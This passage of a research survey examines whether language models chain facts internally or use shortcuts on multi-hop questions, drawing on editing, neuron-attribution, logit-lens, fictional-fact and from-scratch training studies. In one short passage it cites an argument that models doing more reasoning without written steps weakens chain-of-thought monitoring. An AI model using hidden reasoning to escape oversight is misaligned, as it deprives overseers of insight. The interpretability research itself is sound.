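Ju and colleagues looked for traces of shortcuts inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They reasoned that a model which chains single facts should use many of the same neurons for the multi-hop question as for the separate single-hop questions. To find the important neurons, they raised each one from zero to its normal value w̄ in m = 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

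Attr(w) = (w̄ / m) Σ ∂P(k w̄ / m) / ∂w, for k = 1 to m

They kept neurons that scored above a threshold v, normally 0.2, and calculated the overlap

O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

where N_single contains the important neurons for the single-hop questions and N_multi those for the multi-hop question. A lower O is meant to indicate a shortcut. This table gives O as a percentage.

| Prompt | Joint appearances | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.3 |
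|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with direct answers | 10 or fewer | 3.09 | 3.41 | 7.67 |
| Examples with direct answers | More than 10 | 2.40 | 2.89 | 6.76 |
| Written reasoning | 10 or fewer | 3.01 | 3.61 | 8.08 |
| Written reasoning | More than 10 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 7.82 |

Ju and colleagues concluded that models use more shortcuts when the pair is common and when they answer without writing out their reasoning, but the differences are small. At the main threshold, O falls from 3.41% for rarer pairs to 2.89% for common ones when models answer directly, and from 3.61% to 3.46% when they write out their reasoning. O is lower for common pairs in all six comparisons. The effect of written reasoning reverses in one case, for rarer pairs at v = 0.1.

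The absolute values of O are low partly because of how it is defined. Ju and colleagues report that the single-hop questions together activate about ten times as many important neurons as the multi-hop question. Even if every neuron in N_multi were also in N_single, O would be only about 10%. A prompt that activates more neurons can raise O without changing how the model reaches the answer.

The figures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-J processes common and rare pairs slightly differently. They don't show what fraction of answers come from shortcuts, or that any particular answer does. A low overlap could also mean the model retrieves the same fact with different neurons when the fact is part of a chain.

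### Editing the fact that supplies the intermediate concept

Editing a fact in the model, such as making Houston the capital of Texas, tests more directly whether the answer depends on that fact. An example from Ju and colleagues edits the first hop instead. The question is "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?", and the answer is Asia because the host country is Japan. After an edit that makes France the host, a model that uses the country to reach its answer should output "Europe", while one that has linked the Games directly to Asia will still output "Asia".

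The edit resembles swapping Japan for France in the model's activations, but it changes the model's weights instead. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know which activations represent the country to run the test.

Ju and colleagues used three methods to edit the facts behind their 3,000 questions in GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They asked each multi-hop question in three wordings and sorted the failures into three groups: the model had not learned the edited single facts, it had learned them but still gave the old multi-hop answer, or it gave some other wrong answer. They attributed the old answers to shortcuts.

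They report that shortcuts caused approximately 20% of failures, but their results table suggests that this figure is a share of all edited cases, including the successful ones. Depending on the model and the method, 14.6% to 24.1% of all edited cases produced the old answer in at least one of the three wordings, with an average of 19.9%. Only about 11% produced it in all three.

Old answers were more common for pairs that often appeared together, as the shortcut explanation predicts. For pairs that had appeared together more than ten times, Ju and colleagues also set to zero the neurons that mattered most for the original multi-hop answer. Old answers became less frequent in all six combinations of model and method. But suppressing neurons that support an answer should make that answer less likely whether the model uses a shortcut or reasons through the intermediate steps. A rise in new,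 correct answers would be better evidence, because it would suggest that the model had switched to reasoning through the steps. Success rates rose by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points in five of the six combinations and fell by 1.2 points in the sixth.

The results of this work support the claim that some failed edits look like shortcuts, and that these failures are more common where the training text made shortcuts easier to learn. Pan and colleagues go further than the results do, citing the work as finding that failed edits often stem from "shortcut neurons".

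### Other reasons an edit can fail

A model can also give the old answer because the edit did not reach every place where it stores the fact. ROME, one of the methods Ju and colleagues used, changes the weights W of a single MLP layer. It treats the layer as a memory in which a pattern k\*, the key, retrieves a value. To make k\* retrieve a new value v\*, it sets

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

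and C summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. A different key k receives only the fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* of the change, so the edit weakens as the key departs from the original. It also does nothing if the model looks up the fact in another layer.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit to GPT-J that changed the capital of Spain to Hartford. The model gave the new answer when asked about Spain, but still answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. When a prompt names Spain, the model retrieves the capital in shallow layers. When the model has to infer Spain first, it retrieves the capital in the second hop, in deeper layers that the edit did not change. The model may therefore infer Spain as an intermediate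 step and still retrieve the old capital.

Zhang and colleagues found that after edits with a method called PMET, the model answered 64.29% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.93% when it was the second. They then edited the deeper layers as well, using two-hop prompts. On questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, the model's rate of old answers fell from 41.85% to 24.25%, and its rate of new answers rose from 6.52% to 33.38%. Some of that gain could come from new direct associations, since the extra edits trained the model on two-hop prompts. But the results make an unedited copy of the fact a serious alternative to a shortcut as an explanation for the old answers.

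The benchmark that Ju and colleagues used contains edits to the first hop and edits to the second. The Twitter question edits the second hop, Jack Dorsey's citizenship. If the model still answers "United States", it may have linked Twitter directly to the country, or it may have identified Dorsey and then retrieved his old citizenship. The Olympic example is a better test because it edits the first hop.

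First-hop edits can fail for other reasons too. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME to different layers of GPT-J. After a first-hop edit at layer 5, the model answered 92.5% of reworded questions about the edited fact and 90.8% of questions about the second hop, but only 28.3% of the two-hop questions. With the same edits at layer 20, it answered only 3.3% of the two-hop questions. Any shortcuts learned in training were the same in both experiments, so they cannot explain the difference between layers.

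Part of the drop came from wording, because only 31.7% of the reworded single questions succeeded at layer 20. The rest probably came from timing, since a first-hop fact that becomes available at layer 20 may be too late for the layers that carry out the second hop. Second-hop edits showed the opposite trend, with success rising from 3.9% at layer 5 to 10.0% at layer 20. *CaKE* (2025) reports the same pattern for WISE, a method that edits later layers and did worse on first-hop edits than on second-hop edits.

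He and colleagues found that an edit can also be too strong. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building. When asked which country the tallest building is in, the model may give the first-hop answer, "Eiffel Tower", instead of "France". Among the questions that the model would have answered correctly if the researchers had ruled out the first-hop answer, it made this error on 29.8% after edits at layer 5, compared with 3.2% before editing.

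*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the benchmark's 3,000 expected answers become wrong when researchers load many edits at once, because an edit for one question changes a fact that another question depends on.

If a model still gives the old answer after an edit, that is weak evidence of a shortcut unless the experimenter can show that the new fact was available at the point in the reasoning where it is used. The experimenter could check this by asking a second question that relies on the same edited fact but whose subject and answer rarely appear together. If the edit changes the answer to the second question but not the first, a shortcut becomes much more likely. If the model stops giving the old answer, that doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a strong edit can override one.

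### Classifying correct answers by the facts recalled

Failed edits are weak evidence of how an unedited model answers. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) examined correct answers from three unedited models, using 4,550 two-hop questions. For each single fact, the researchers found the neurons that contributed most to the answer. They counted the fact as not recalled if the average activation of these neurons was much lower during the two-hop question than during the single-hop question.

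They classified a correct answer as multi-hop reasoning if the model had recalled both facts, and as a shortcut otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers classified as shortcuts.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning, no examples | Written reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.25 | 29.16 | 8.77 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 39.49 | 35.74 | 10.98 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 28.11 | 4.34 | 2.35 |

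In most of the shortcut cases, the model had recalled the second fact but not the first, which the researchers interpret as skipping the intermediate step. For the Dallas question, the neurons for "the capital of Texas is Austin" would be active, but those for "Dallas is in Texas" would not.

A chain could also produce this pattern. The researchers chose the first-hop neurons because those neurons help the model output "Texas". In the two-hop question, the model has to use Texas without outputting it, so some of these neurons might stay inactive. The second-hop neurons help the model output "Austin", which is the right answer whether or not the model uses Texas. The method assumes that the same neurons indicate a fact in every context. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that models look up facts in different layers in single-hop and two-hop questions makes that assumption doubtful.

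The answers depend on these neurons: setting those for both facts to zero made 64–92% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4–26% for random neurons. Setting only the first-hop neurons to zero made about a third of the correct answers wrong. The other two thirds may have come from shortcuts, or the model may have worked out the first hop with neurons that the method did not identify. The percentages in the table are therefore better suited to comparing prompts than to estimating how often models take shortcuts.

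### Separating latent reasoning from shortcuts by readout

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, tried to build a classifier for individual questions. To get examples of each type for LLaMA-2 7B, they started with 4,728 two-hop questions and used partial inputs and rewordings to find shortcuts.

| Reason for the shortcut label | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answer depended on the exact wording | 132 |
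| Model answered without the subject | 728 |
| Model answered without the relation | 1,018 |
| Total | 1,878 |

They labelled a question as latent reasoning if it passed these tests, the model knew both single facts, and the model's written reasoning went through the expected intermediate concept. Only 328 questions qualified. The remaining 2,522 fell into neither group, so the two totals cannot be used to estimate how common each type is.

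They then applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. The attribute rate of an entity, AR, is the fraction of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages about that entity. With b for the intermediate concept and o for the answer, their measure is

ARR = log(AR(b) / AR(o))

A positive ARR indicates latent reasoning, and zero or a negative value indicates a shortcut. On the latent-reasoning questions, the average rates were 58% for the intermediate concept and 38% for the answer, which gives an ARR of about 0.42. On the shortcut questions, the rates were 5% and 35%, which gives an ARR of about −1.95. The measure correctly classified 90.31% of the shortcut questions and 87.78% of the latent-reasoning questions. Results on seven other models were similar.

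This accuracy measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which have the same weaknesses as partial-input tests. A model that answers "The spouse of Imagine is" by using John Lennon as the intermediate concept would still receive a shortcut label. A composed relation could pass every filter and be counted as latent reasoning. The two groups of questions may also differ in what the model knows. Yang, Sun and colleagues required the model to know the single facts for the latent-reasoning questions, but list no such condition for the shortcut questions. If the intermediate concept is missing on a shortcut question, the model may never have learned the first hop.

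Better support comes from an experiment in which they created the shortcut themselves. They trained LLaMA-2 7B further on text that placed subjects and answers together, such as a question about the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country followed directly by "Paris". On the latent-reasoning questions, the average rate for the intermediate concept fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate for the answer barely changed, from 38% to 37%. The ARR of these averages fell from 0.42 to about −0.32, from the latent-reasoning side to the shortcut side. The measure therefore moves in the right direction when a shortcut is deliberately added, although the averages do not show how many individual questions changed class.

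## Questions and training data that leave no shortcut

Yang, Sun and colleagues deliberately gave LLaMA-2 a shortcut and measured the change. Other researchers choose questions or training text that give the model no chance to learn one. If the two separate facts are the only link between the question and the answer in the training data, the causal graph has no arrow x → y. A model that answers correctly more often than chance must then have combined the facts through some intermediate concept. Researchers can conclude this without examining the model's activations.

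The Dallas question cannot rule out a shortcut, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin. Even with a better question, a correct answer doesn't show which intermediate concept the model used, or in which layers. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have no way to combine the two facts, or may find the intermediate concept too late to use it.

### Filtering real questions

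Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset in 2024 to exclude questions whose starting entity and answer appear together in training data. It contains 7,232 two-hop questions about real people, universities and cities. They started from Wikidata and paired relations that few people would write about together, such as a person's year of birth and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. Among other filters, they left out facts that change over time, such as who runs a company, and relations with very few possible answers, such as a person's blood type.

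| Filter | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linked relations | Combinations that people often mention directly | The creator of a novel's main character |
| Other connections | Subjects and answers with a different well-known link | Scarlett Johansson and the United States |
| Revealing names | Subjects whose names give away the intermediate concept | The University of Washington |
| Several answers | Facts with more than one correct answer | A person's children |
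| Joint appearance | Subjects and answers found in the same document | Any pair of names for the two |
| Guessing | Questions the model also answers with key parts deleted | "In the year the person was born…" |
| Written steps | Answers that first state the intermediate concept | "India", followed by its national anthem |

Yang and colleagues explain the task with an Olympics question about Johansson that fails their own second filter. She was born in the United States, which is also the answer, so a model could get it right just by associating her with that country. To filter out such questions, they showed each name on its own to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and dropped the question if either model guessed the country. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passed this test.

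Yang and colleagues applied the joint-appearance filter to about 100,000 questions. Most companies do not publish their training text, so the researchers searched six public collections containing about 4.8 billion different documents in total. They discarded a question if any name for its subject appeared in the same document as any name for its answer. About 32,000 questions remained, most of them about years, and the researchers then reduced the number of year questions. They also required the two entities in each single fact to appear together at least once in Dolma, so that a model had a chance to learn each hop separately.

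Their measure, latent composability, covers only questions for which the model knows both facts:

latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly) / (two-hop questions with both facts known)

Questions that the model answers by guessing or by writing out the steps are removed from both the number of correct answers and the total. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 10 of them correctly, but also answers 4 of those 10 correctly when the subject is missing. Its score is 6/96, or about 6%, instead of 10%. This filter tends to make the score too low, because it removes only correct answers, and the model may have reasoned through the intermediate concept in some of them.

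### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best had low scores overall, but the type of intermediate concept made an enormous difference.

| Model | All questions | Country as intermediate concept | Year as intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall score is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions go through a year, while only 166 go through a country. Those 166 can account for at most about 140 of GPT-4o's 438 correct answers, so most of its correct answers came from kinds of question it usually got wrong. With a different mix of questions, the same model could have scored 10% or 80%, and neither score would measure its general ability to combine facts.

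GPT-4o composed 92.8% of the facts it knew when it could write out its reasoning, so missing knowledge does not explain the gap on questions whose intermediate concept is a year. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have more often learned facts about countries together, or already combined. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, they also recovered the intermediate concept more often from phrases that describe a country than from phrases that describe a year.

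The country result also has weaknesses. Of the 166 questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, so the high score is little evidence of how models handle other facts. The name filter relied on two small models and missed some names that hint at the country. One question in the paper asks for the anthem of the country where Rishi Bankim Chandra Colleges is based. A model could associate such a name directly with India's anthem, even if the college and the anthem never appeared in the same document.

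When Yang and colleagues built a comparison dataset with the same mix of question types but none of these precautions, models scored about three times as high on average. The filters therefore remove many shortcuts, but a closed model may still have been trained on text that contains the subject and answer together. As a partial check, the researchers used Google to search for web pages containing both, and the high scores on certain types of question persisted.

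OLMo 7B, an open model, allows a stricter test because its developers published its training sequences in order. Yang and colleagues could confirm that the subject and answer had never appeared together in any sequence. They examined 557 saved versions of the model and found 110 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first, which is the order a chain requires. The count of 13 out of 110 is generous because checking hundreds of versions gives the model many chances to be right once.

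### Current models without written reasoning

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, avoided questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text by writing ones that nobody would have a reason to ask. One is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Someone writing about Nikola Tesla's death would have no reason to mention the element with that number. Longer questions add steps, going from an age to a year, from the year to the winner of an Oscar, and from the winner to a date of birth.

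Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president" because they appear so often next to a person's name that a model could treat them as another name for that person. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so only a few of the questions are faulty or obscure.

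Models had to answer immediately. In some runs, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler text is the same for every question, so it can't contain intermediate results, but it gives the model more token positions to work in before answering.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
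| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better.

The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because Gemini's developers do not let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports this estimate, because hidden written reasoning should have allowed it to answer many of those too.

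In a further experiment, Greenblatt separated recalling facts from combining them by putting a table in the prompt for each hop, such as a list of every Nobel Prize in Physics by year. When he also repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. A model can therefore carry out several lookups in a row within one forward pass, but it seems to have difficulty retrieving facts from its weights in the right order.

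OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further in an informal test of 24 newly written questions. Four of the questions led to the same chemical element through different numbers of steps. The shortest asked about the airport that serves Belgrade, and the longer ones described Belgrade instead of naming it.

| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
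| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

All four questions begin with the same words and have the same answer, so a guess based on that shared opening would have scored about the same each time. Astra's accuracy fell as the route became longer, which suggests that it had to resolve the added steps. The percentages come from 20 to 50 attempts at each question, so they measure how reliably Astra answers these four questions, not how many similar questions it could answer.

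draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that models which predict text better also do more without written reasoning, and cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once. Experiments on small models suggest why that might help with a second hop.

### Teaching a model invented facts

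A model may have already read the answer to even the most unlikely question about real people. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem by training existing models on statements about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models for the birth city of Russ's spouse. Because the characters were invented, no earlier text could have linked Russ to Showing.

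The experiment used 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question with its answer, to show the model the task. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the two-hop questions for those 243 chains.

All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also looked for partial success by measuring how much probability each model gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for cities picked from other questions.

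One explanation is that, as in edited models, the layers that hold Hay's birthplace may run before the model has retrieved Hay. Balesni and colleagues point out that this timing problem can't fully explain the failures, because facts placed in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. They also enforced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but the model still failed the two-hop questions.

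They also tried to create the intermediate concept directly. During training, they rewarded Llama when the logit lens could decode "Hay" from an activation at layer 10. Llama learned to do this for the chains in its training data but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers did not improve.

The result changed in a separate experiment where only the first fact was invented. Researchers trained Llama on the statement that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The fact about Scala's creator came from Llama's original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If a correct answer requires both facts, Llama could have answered at most about 64%, so it combined the facts in roughly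 a third of the cases where it could have.

This is some of the clearest behavioural evidence for latent reasoning. The fictional person appears in no text about Scala's creator, so a stored association can't explain the answer. In another of the datasets, the same person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess facts about Finland from the name alone, though it could not guess a favourite programming language that way.

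The two experiments show that language models can sometimes combine separately learned facts in one forward pass, as Llama did with Scala. But knowing both facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them, since all four models failed with Russ and Hay. The results don't show how often a model combines two facts that it learned in its original training, as in the Dallas question, because adding facts to a finished model in a short extra round of training may store them differently.

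Models also succeeded with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that they chained the facts because, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can learn to associate the two directly.

### How long training produces a two-step circuit

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch controls every fact and combination of facts in its training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a made-up world of entities and relations in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. A fact has the form (e₁, r₁) → e₂, and a two-hop question has the form (e₁, r₁, r₂) → e₃. The training data included all the single facts and some of the two-hop answers, and the researchers tested the models on the remaining two-hop questions.

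The models first memorised the two-hop answers in the training data and failed on new questions. They began to answer new questions only after training continued far beyond that point, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Early on, the activation that represented the intermediate entity had very little influence on the answer. Its influence grew during the late improvement, until the lower layers retrieved e₂ at the r₁ token and the upper layers used it to find e₃ at the r₂ token. With the same training data throughout, the models moved from direct associations to a chain.

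The speed of this change depended most on the ratio of two-hop answers to single facts in the training data, and less on the total amount of data. A model with many two-hop answers to memorise gains more from learning a general procedure. Balesni and colleagues note that their data contained only one two-hop fact for each intermediate person, which may have put too little pressure on the model to learn such a procedure.

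The chain that Wang and colleagues found worked for new combinations of facts when each fact had appeared in other two-hop examples, but not when the model had seen the facts only on their own.

### Why the second hop fails on new combinations

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the second hop. Its made-up world had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 facts in all. The model saw 5% of the facts only on their own. The two-hop training examples used the other facts, and there were 273,600 of them, about a third of the roughly 800,000 two-hop questions possible. Because the facts were random, guessing from the last relation alone would succeed about once in 200 attempts.

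They then tested every combination of the two kinds of fact. The last column gives results for a looped version of the model.

| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop training | Improves later | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
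| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could handle an unfamiliar first hop but not an unfamiliar second one. The logit lens showed e₂ at the r₁ token by layer 5 of 8, after which e₃ began to rise at the r₂ token. To check that this layer carried the entity itself, the researchers replaced its activation with one from a different fact that also led to e₂. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it did not, and this change came at about the same time as the model improved on new questions. Replacing the activation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the information in it.

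That patch also guards against the mistake, described earlier, of inserting an activation that already contains the final answer. The inserted activation came from a single fact about e₂ unrelated to r₂, so it could supply the entity but not the answer. The researchers also replaced the last relation with one from another question, to remove any trace of e₃ that the model might have computed in an earlier layer.

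The first hop therefore worked, even for the unfamiliar facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the second hop fails because the model learns to look up the second fact in its lower layers. When (e₂, r₂) → e₃ appears on its own in training, e₂ is a token in the input, so the lower layers can find e₃ immediately and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, e₂ becomes available around layer 5, after the layers that store the fact have already run. The upper layers can look up a fact about an inferred entity only if they learned that particular fact from two-hop training.

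To test this, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the last layer's activation from an earlier one at the same position:

h_last ≈ W h_5

The fit was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished result. It was much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine e₂ and r₂. A good linear fit doesn't prove that a layer does nothing else, but a second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers trained the upper layers further on the reserved facts, presented as pairs of activations instead of tokens. Performance on the failed questions improved substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions.

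The looped model solves the same problem without extra training data. It runs four layers, then runs them again on the result, so the layers that store (e₂, r₂) → e₃ can use it after the model has found e₂. This works only if the model represents an inferred entity much as it represents the same entity given as input. The cosine similarity between the two representations was about zero (−0.003) in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. On questions built from real Wikidata facts in ordinary English, the looped GPT-style model still correctly answered 79% of questions with an unfamiliar second hop and 66% with two unfamiliar hops.

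This account would also explain the pattern in the experiments with invented people. The model learned where Hay was born from sentences that named Hay, so it might find the city only when "Hay" is in the input. Scala is different because the model's long original training probably included many texts in which it had to infer a language and then use facts about it. Balesni and colleagues similarly proposed that a model learns to represent Hay as an answer to one question but not as the starting point of another. Nobody has tested whether the explanation from an eight-layer model holds for GPT-4o.

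### How much training data a chain needs

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the study of friends and birthdays described earlier, tried to supply the missing experience. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added two-hop statements about some of them in nine formats. The best format raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people who appeared in such statements, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2% in every format.

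Statements that named the intermediate person, used alone, left accuracy at about 2%. Statements that left the person out, as the test questions do, raised it to 54–71%. But this improvement doesn't show that the model reasons in steps, because if the training text states the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend, a model can memorise that as a single fact. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations specific to each person, not a reusable procedure.

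Models need far more training data to learn longer chains. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn Implicit Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn all three, and probes and interventions indicated that they retrieved the intermediate entities one after another, in successively deeper layers. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the training data needed grew exponentially. The number of possible questions grows in a similar way. With 20 facts per entity, each starting entity has 400 two-hop, 8,000 three-hop and 160,000 four-hop questions. Teaching the shorter chains first reduced the data required but didn't remove the problem.

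A chain can also develop without special two-hop examples, but apparently only at a large scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a November 2026 comparison of models pretrained on ordinary public text. Every model could give a person's birth year in one hop. When the prompt required an intermediate person, most models scored close to chance, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated background text removed most of that advantage. Small models trained from scratch may therefore fail at something that larger ones learn, so experiments on them provide limited evidence about Claude or GPT-6.

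### Arithmetic models that skip the steps

In a made-up world of random facts, a model can avoid chaining facts together only by memorising, but arithmetic also allows other shortcuts. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on multi-step addition and subtraction problems. When the steps always came in the same order, the models worked through them one at a time internally and could solve new problems. When the order varied, they learned a shortcut that only worked for some problems.

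If m = 7 + 2, n = m − 4 and p = n + 3, the intermediate values are 9 and 5, and the answer is p = 8. A model can get the same answer without working out m or n by adding all the written numbers with their signs, 7 + 2 − 4 + 3 = 8. If the last step is instead p = 12 − n, the correct answer is 12 − 5 = 7, but adding the written numbers gives 7 + 2 − 4 + 12 = 17. The shortcut fails because subtracting n reverses the sign of every number that went into it.

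The accuracy of models trained on varied orders was high but dropped sharply when a variable was the number being subtracted. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger language models that had to answer without written reasoning. A model can reach the right result on such a test without the intermediate values, even if the problems are entirely new and the questions and answers never appear together in the training data.

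## What a missing intermediate step shows

If an arithmetic model adds up the signed numbers, it never works out m or n, and a readout that finds neither value is correct. But a readout can also miss a value that the model does represent. If the logit lens finds no trace of Texas in the Dallas question, the model may have gone straight from Dallas to Austin, or it may represent Texas in a form the lens cannot translate or at a token or layer that nobody checked. In longer questions, the model may have merged two steps and carried out the rest in order.

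### Telling the causes apart

| Why the concept is missing | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| It sits at another token or layer | Repeat the readout and the patch at every token and layer | The concept appears, or patching changes the answer, somewhere else |
| The readout misses its form | Copy in a whole activation from a different question about California | The model answers "Sacramento" |
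| The model merged two steps | In a longer chain, swap the concepts before and after the missing one | Those swaps change the answer, but swapping the missing concept does not |
| The model never computed it | Insert California by a method that works on similar questions | The model still answers "Austin" |

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a way to narrow down where to look for the intermediate concept. The researchers score each attention head on a question that asks for the intermediate concept, on the full two-hop question, and on a question that names the concept and asks only for the answer. A head that carries an inferred concept forward should matter when the model has to infer the concept, but not when the question supplies it. The researchers then apply Patchscopes to the layer that contains the head. With a question in Korean, this made the model write about Australia, the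 correct intermediate concept. The check is lenient because it counts any mention of the name in the generated text as a success.

The form of a concept matters because readouts differ in which forms they can detect. After Yan and colleagues modified the Jacobian lens, it was better on average at showing the correct intermediate concepts, although the model had not changed. Patching avoids this problem because it does not translate activations into words. A researcher could copy an activation from "The governor of the state that contains Yosemite is" into the Dallas question. If the model answers "Sacramento", the activation probably carried California in a form that the second hop can use. A source prompt about Oakland would be a worse choice, because the activation might carry the city instead of the state, and the model could reach "Sacramento" through a direct association with Oakland.

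It is harder to show that the model never computed Texas, because no search can cover every form the representation might take. The best evidence comes from an intervention known to work on other prompts. Suppose that inserting California changes the answer for Houston and Denver, where the state can be detected inside the model, but not for Dallas. The answer for Dallas then probably does not depend on the state, although the model might still represent Texas as a by-product.

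### The eight versions of a four-hop chain

In the Dallas question, merging the two steps gives a direct association. More generally, a chain of k hops has k − 1 intermediate concepts, and a model can use or leave out each one, so there are 2^(k−1) versions of the chain, including the full chain and the direct route. A four-hop question, for example, has eight versions.

A model completing "The river that flows through the capital of the country where the author of *Les Misérables* was born is" could follow the full chain from the novel to Victor Hugo, France, Paris and finally the Seine. It could also get from the title to Paris without the author or the country, because much of the novel is set in that city.

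The table shows the answer each version predicts after a swap. The replacements lead to different rivers, so readers can tell a successful swap from general disruption.

| Version | Hugo → Jane Austen | France → Italy | Paris → Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel → Hugo → France → Paris → Seine | Thames | Tiber | Danube |
| Novel → France → Paris → Seine | Seine | Tiber | Danube |
| Novel → Hugo → Paris → Seine | Thames | Seine | Danube |
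| Novel → Hugo → France → Seine | Thames | Tiber | Seine |
| Novel → Hugo → Seine | Thames | Seine | Seine |
| Novel → France → Seine | Seine | Tiber | Seine |
| Novel → Paris → Seine | Seine | Seine | Danube |
| Novel → Seine | Seine | Seine | Seine |

All eight rows differ, so three perfect swaps would identify which version the model uses, if it uses only one. But swaps can fail for the reasons given earlier, and a failed swap makes a chain look shorter than it is. For example, if the France swap is too weak, the full chain will look like the version that goes straight from Hugo to Paris.

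Three successful swaps also don't prove that the concepts form a single chain, because Hugo and France might each promote the answer "Seine" separately. To check, a researcher can swap Hugo for Austen while holding the representation of France at its original value. If Hugo affects the answer only through France, the model should go back to answering "Seine".

### Tasks with and without a visible middle step

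In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the intermediate concept f(x) in 18 kinds of two-step task of the form y = g(f(x)). The tasks cover translation, arithmetic, spelling, colours, and facts about people, places and products.

| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
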